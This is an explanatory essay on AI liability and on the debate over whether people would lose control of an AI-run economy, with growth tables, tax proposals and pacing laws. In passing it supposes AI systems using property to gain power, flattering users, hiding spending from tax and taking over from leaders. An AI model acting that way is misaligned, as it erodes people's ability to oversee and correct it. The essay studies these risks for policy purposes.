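Courts can't make an AI pay, so victims have to claim against a person or a company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

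If an AI agent does something that neither its user nor its developer could have foreseen, a victim may be unable to show that either was careless. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, partly so that courts could hold them accountable. An AI that needed money for its own goals might obey the law to avoid a fine. But companies could use such a rule to shift blame onto an AI that couldn't pay, and AI systems could use their property rights to gain power.

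The EU is making it easier to claim against developers. A directive covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, and a victim must show that it was defective but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used solely for business. A hotel couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of repairing its damaged floor, but a neighbour might be able to recover the cost of repairing her drains. The EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so most claims against firms that use AI still depend on national law.

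Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose an AI-run company has $50,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the owner expects to lose only $500, because limited liability protects the rest of her money. If better oversight cost $10,000 a year and halved the risk, it would prevent $25,000 of expected harm a year but save the owner only $250, so she wouldn't buy it. Courts sometimes make owners pay when the owners have abused a company's limited liability. Ohio's bill would allow this when owners had deliberately underfunded an AI company to avoid paying for damage, but courts can't do this if an LLC has no owner.

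The wholesaler has stock, a warehouse and a reputation to lose, so liability gives it a reason to check its AI. In the earlier example, making it liable for the full $800 was enough to preserve the $4 review. But liability also encourages the owner to rely on whoever makes fewer costly mistakes. While the AI is worse than the human buyer, the threat of lawsuits slows delegation, but once the AI is clearly better, the same threat gives the owner a reason to stop the buyer from overruling it.

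## Whether people would keep control of an AI-run economy

The owner of an AI-run wholesaler might stop overruling her AI, but she would still own the warehouse, receive the profit and vote in elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rights like hers would gradually lose their force if the economy no longer needed people. Their critics think whoever owned the AI would stay in charge, and are more worried that there might be very few owners.

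### The argument in six steps

Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes through the six claims that make up Kulveit and colleagues' case:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because these systems need their work and thought.
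3. As AI replaces that work, people's influence weakens, including the influence they exercise on purpose.
4. Some incentives already reward things that harm people, and AI would follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

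Most of the argument depends on the third claim. Workers lose influence when nobody needs their work, but it is less obvious why voters would, since people don't need a job to vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer this in the fifth claim. Suppose warehouse workers and clerks want a law that restricts AI purchasing. Today they can strike, and ministers know that much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. If ten AI companies paid most of the tax instead, ministers would worry more about those companies moving abroad than about a strike. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying, and voters might get most of their news from AI. The workers could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power and would find it harder to agree on what to vote for.

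All of this could happen even if AI is "aligned", meaning that it pursues the aims people intend it to pursue. In an online exchange with a critic, Kulveit said the argument still holds if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Mowshowitz agrees, and would add as a seventh claim that people will increasingly set AI systems up to act on their own, because those who do will outcompete those who don't. He also thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out the threat of revolt. Even brutal dictatorships have had to keep most of their subjects alive to work and fight, and AI could remove that need too.

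### Growing richer and directing less

Relative disempowerment can happen while everyone gets richer. Suppose a country's productive assets are worth 100. People direct 90 of that, deciding what to build and whom to supply, and leave the other 10 to AI. The assets people direct grow by 5% a year, and those left to AI grow by 15%.

| Year | Assets people direct | Assets left to AI | Share people direct |
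|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 40 | 78% |
| 20 | 239 | 164 | 59% |
| 30 | 389 | 662 | 37% |
| 40 | 634 | 2,679 | 19% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 10,837 | 9% |

After 30 years, the assets that people direct have more than quadrupled, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to about 37%, even though nobody has taken assets from anyone else. People may still legally own every asset in both columns, in which case the wealth statistics would show only that they had become ten times richer.

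*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome. If advanced AI respects human property, people and AI could each accumulate machines and buildings, and the human part of the economy would continue while its share of the total gradually shrank toward zero. AI would own the capital it accumulated, so people wouldn't even legally own the faster-growing part of the economy.

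In the table, owners never move their money to AI, though they would have good reason to. If they handed over 5% of the assets they direct to AI at the end of each year, total wealth after 30 years would be 2,768 instead of 1,051, and people would direct only 3% of it. But 15% growth may not last. Over 50 years it would multiply assets by more than a thousand, and shortages of land or energy could easily stop it before then.

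It isn't obviously bad for people to direct a smaller share of the economy. Any one person today directs almost none of it and rarely minds. But other people direct the rest, and because they also need food, clean air and somewhere to live, much of what they build suits that person too. AI doesn't have these needs, so the assets it directs might not serve people as well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. City residents, for example, don't run the waterworks, but they are content as long as they get clean water and can have someone replaced when they don't.

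### When a small share stops being enough

Absolute disempowerment means that people can't secure even their basic needs. A falling share of assets can lead to this because some necessities, such as land, are in fixed supply. Suppose people and AI systems bid for land in proportion to the assets they direct, and growing enough food for everyone takes 10% of the land. In the table, people can no longer afford that much after year 48, even though the assets they direct are by then worth more than ten times what they were at the start.

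If people also owned the other assets, they could sell some to buy the land. They would go hungry only if they could no longer use what they owned, or if most of them had never owned much.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson expects keeping everyone alive would be very cheap. Rough figures support him. Supporting 8 billion people at $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion, about a third of world output today but only 0.3% of an economy 100 times as large. This is reassuring if food and housing don't become more expensive as the economy grows, and if whoever controls the money wants to spend it this way. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a government or a very rich owner might prefer to support something else, such as AI systems modelled on the best of humanity.

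### If people own the machines

Davidson accepts that people would eventually earn no wages. But if AI systems earned none either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of their compute, because developers can quickly make more copies. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Since people would still have most of the money to spend, companies would have to keep making what people wanted.

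For example, a billion AI workers might each earn $1.00 an hour and pay $0.98 of it to rent compute. The owners of the compute would receive $8.6 trillion a year, and the AI workers would save $175 billion, or 2% of their earnings. One of Kulveit's co-authors objects that some AI systems, like some companies, would earn much more than they cost to run and reinvest the difference. They might also pass off their own consumption as business spending, which would make it hard to tax. With these numbers, who owns the compute matters much more than AI savings, which would become important only if AI could, for a long time, invest them better than people's own AI advisers could.

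Few people own much capital, so Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that power becomes concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing control despite AI being aligned is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives a reason to expect concentration. Once anyone can use AI to analyse public information, the money to act on it becomes the scarce resource. Investors may then earn the most by pooling their capital and letting a few people or AI agents decide how to use it.

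An economy that 500 billionaires control is different from one that nobody controls, though a warehouse worker who owns nothing might hardly notice. Other people can tax, sue or outvote the billionaires, at least until the billionaires also control the courts and the police.

Davidson also asks how the people at the top could lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and they deal with one another often enough to agree on a response. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards, and that leaders who refused such a deal could lose to those who took it. Another problem with Davidson's argument is that leaders often choose bad advisers even when good ones are available.

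Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his story, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and people who want the truth become a shrinking minority. He found this "more convincing than I expected", though still unlikely. The story weakens his main argument somewhat, because his confidence in owners depends on companies selling truthful AI and owners wanting to buy it.

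### What an owner can do with her property

Kulveit illustrates the gap between ownership and control with Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the Middle Ages the king had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no influence over how the government uses them. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it is poor evidence that people could lose control without noticing.

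Pensions are a closer comparison. A nurse with a workplace pension may own small parts of hundreds of companies, most of which she couldn't name. She gets the income from these holdings, but a fund manager votes on her behalf, so she has almost no control over the companies. This usually works well enough because regulators inspect the fund and the companies still need customers and staff.

The wholesaler's owner controls her business only if she can understand it, redirect it and withdraw from it. Understanding it may become easier if she can buy a truthful AI adviser, which could teach her far more about the business than the nurse will ever know about her pension fund.

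Redirecting an AI-run business costs its owner money. Suppose her business is worth $1 million and grows by 15% a year. If she tells the AI to keep the human drivers and buy from local suppliers, growth falls to 5%, and after ten years the business is worth $1.6 million instead of $4.0 million. She is free to make that choice, but owners who make it will direct a shrinking share of the economy.

An owner who dislikes what her AI-run company is doing can easily sell it, but it will carry on as before under someone else. If owners everywhere felt the same way, they couldn't all sell, because somebody has to buy. They would have to close the companies or replace the AI managers, which would be very hard, especially if those companies supplied the country's food and electricity. Ownership therefore protects one person's wealth much better than it protects people's control of the economy as a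 whole.

### States and people who don't work

People can rely on their property only as far as courts and police protect it. Kulveit says people would depend more on the state if they lived on investments and benefits. Davidson replies that property already depends entirely on the state. Both seem to be right, because the state would be no more necessary than it is now, but its failures would do more harm. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

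Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, look for evidence in rentier states, which are funded mainly by oil revenue instead of taxes on people's work. They write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Citizens there are fairly comfortable but can't vote out the king or the sultan, so their position is closer to relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. These cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. But even oil states need doctors, soldiers and builders, so we can't learn from them how a state would treat people it didn't need at all.

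Retired people are a more encouraging example. Most do no paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger people support them partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, nearly every voter would have the same interest in generous payments. However, retired people today have working relatives who would protest and strike if the payments stopped, and in a fully automated economy nobody could strike.

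### A drift that never makes the news

In the table above, the share of assets that people direct never falls by more than 2.3 percentage points in a year, and the assets themselves grow every year, so no single year looks like a crisis. Davidson finds the slow pace reassuring, because people would understand the problem much better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. He suggests leaving most of the work on it until then.

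Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes early, while they still depend on their citizens. The two positions are partly compatible, since research may well get easier with time while legislation gets harder. A government that waited until people directed only half of the assets would act in year 25, when those who profited from the AI-run half would have a lot of money to spend on opposing the taxes.

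Slow harm can last a long time even when people notice it. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose rapidly, a period that economic historians call Engels' pause. From 1811, textile workers smashed machines in protest, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death. By contrast, the flash crash of 2010 was over within half an hour, and exchanges were testing common circuit breakers within months.

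Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster, with each change making the next one worse, while leaving out the protests and political movements that could slow or reverse the slide. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming. The history of the machine-breakers supports his view that people would resist, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues, because Parliament sided with the machines' owners.

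Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" only distinguishes this process from a sudden takeover, and that it might last just a few years. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who expected human extinction in 10 to 20 years but an irreversible loss of control in only one to five. If the loss of control can become irreversible, it could do so while people's incomes are still rising.

A sudden transition would be much easier to notice. If the assets left to AI tripled every year instead of growing by 15%, people would direct less than half of the total after just over two years, about one term in the US House of Representatives, and 28% after three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace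 of AI development. Governments can move faster in an emergency, as many did when they closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020. But they mostly used powers they already had, so their response to a sudden transition would depend heavily on the laws they had passed beforehand.

### Taxing AI

A tax could slow the shift a great deal. In the two-pool example, a 50% tax on the growth of the assets left to AI would cut that growth to 7.5% a year. After 30 years those assets would be worth 88 instead of 662, and people would direct 82% of the total, even if the government spent all the revenue. But the country's assets would total 477 instead of 1,051. A neighbouring country without the tax would grow much faster and try to attract the same companies.

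Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to every dollar spent on AI. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, wherever the model ran. The cloud company that hosts the model would check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, it would apply an average rate for that type of model, and if that failed, it would inspect the system from the inside. The plan does not yet cover companies that run models on their own computers.

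The token tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The wholesaler's purchasing AI would therefore be tax-free, and the owner would have as much reason as before to replace her buyer. AI-run companies that traded mainly with one another would pay very little. The tax could raise money to support people, but it would do almost nothing to keep them involved in business decisions.

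A tax on all AI income would cover more of the economy but would be harder to define. Mowshowitz asks what would count as AI income once AI contributed to nearly everything and most people worked under its direction.

### Restricting what AI may own and decide

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets. Mowshowitz doubts that governments could enforce this, because an AI could hold cryptocurrency, operate from a country with looser rules, or pay a person to own assets on its behalf. The restriction also misses much of the problem. If people still legally own all the assets they have handed over to AI to manage, banning AI ownership doesn't change the numbers in the two-pool table.

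*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, letting AI systems hold assets through special companies that have human owners. Courts could then hold an identifiable company liable, and the owners would have a reason to stop an AI from spending the company's money on its own aims. To address the wider loss of control, the paper relies on people's power to vote and regulate, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

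Another proposal is to require a person to make important decisions. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to end up with a "sandwich", in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people answers for the results. They consider this arrangement unstable and expect a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured activity and little human control, unless there are better ways to check AI and price its risks. Mowshowitz points out that an overseer who doesn't understand a decision, and who may lose her job for delaying it, isn't much of a safeguard.

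Davidson thinks that if AI is aligned and more competent than people, refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make them. This is a good argument against making people approve every routine purchase, such as floor cleaner. It is a weaker argument for handing over the rare decisions that determine whether people can change their minds later, such as altering the goals of an AI that runs a power company, removing its off-switch, or selling a region's farmland. These decisions rarely have to be made within seconds, and a board could study twenty of them properly in a year.

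### Spreading ownership and measuring influence

Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. A citizen who received $100,000 and earned 5% on it would have $5,000 a year to spend. A later government could cut a yearly benefit by changing one line in the budget, but it would have to confiscate every voter's investments to stop this income.

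People can also own shares in AI companies directly, but only if the law lets them and they have money to invest. A co-author of Kulveit's objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has since gone public, listing in November, and its shares traded at about $99 at the end of the month.

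A government could instead give each citizen a right to some of the country's compute, which they could use, rent out or withhold. Most people would probably hand their share to whichever manager promised the best return. If ten million citizens chose the same manager, they would split the income equally, but one manager would direct all their compute. A rule that no manager may handle more than 1% of the citizens' compute would ensure at least a hundred managers, though all of them might take advice from the same AI.

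Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure how much influence people still have. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about a bad result. One answer is to decide in advance, for example by passing a law that would tax AI as soon as people directed less than 70% of productive assets. In the two-pool example, the tax would begin in year 15, ten years before AI directed more assets than people did. The law would take effect even if the drift never looked urgent. The difficult part is measurement, because a company could have an employee approve every AI decision without reviewing it and report that a person directed everything.

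### A wait before each new model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would also control the pace of development. The law would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI by making a company wait, after training a leading model, before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times links to pressure from investors. Amodei says this wait may grow longer.

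The table shows how much time this could gain, assuming that each model would otherwise take six months to help produce its successor.

| Wait | Extra time per model | Time for five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5 years |
| 14 days | 8% | 2.7 years |
| 60 days | 33% | 3.3 years |
| 90 days | 49% | 3.7 years |

These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

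One company can't wait long on its own. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting 90 days alone. A federal law would solve this problem among American companies, but not between countries. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

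In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A law would meet part of that objection, as long as the companies didn't write it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and AI companies should remain liable for harm.

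The wait would slow improvements in AI, but it would not directly slow firms' adoption of AI or limit how much authority they give it. It would do little about a drift that takes 30 years, but would help more in a sudden transition, when a few extra months could determine whether a law passed in time.

Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people "must make wise use of the time we gain". A 90-day wait for each of five models would gain at most about 15 months. The European Commission has proposed postponing the AI Act's oversight rules for hiring by up to 16 months.
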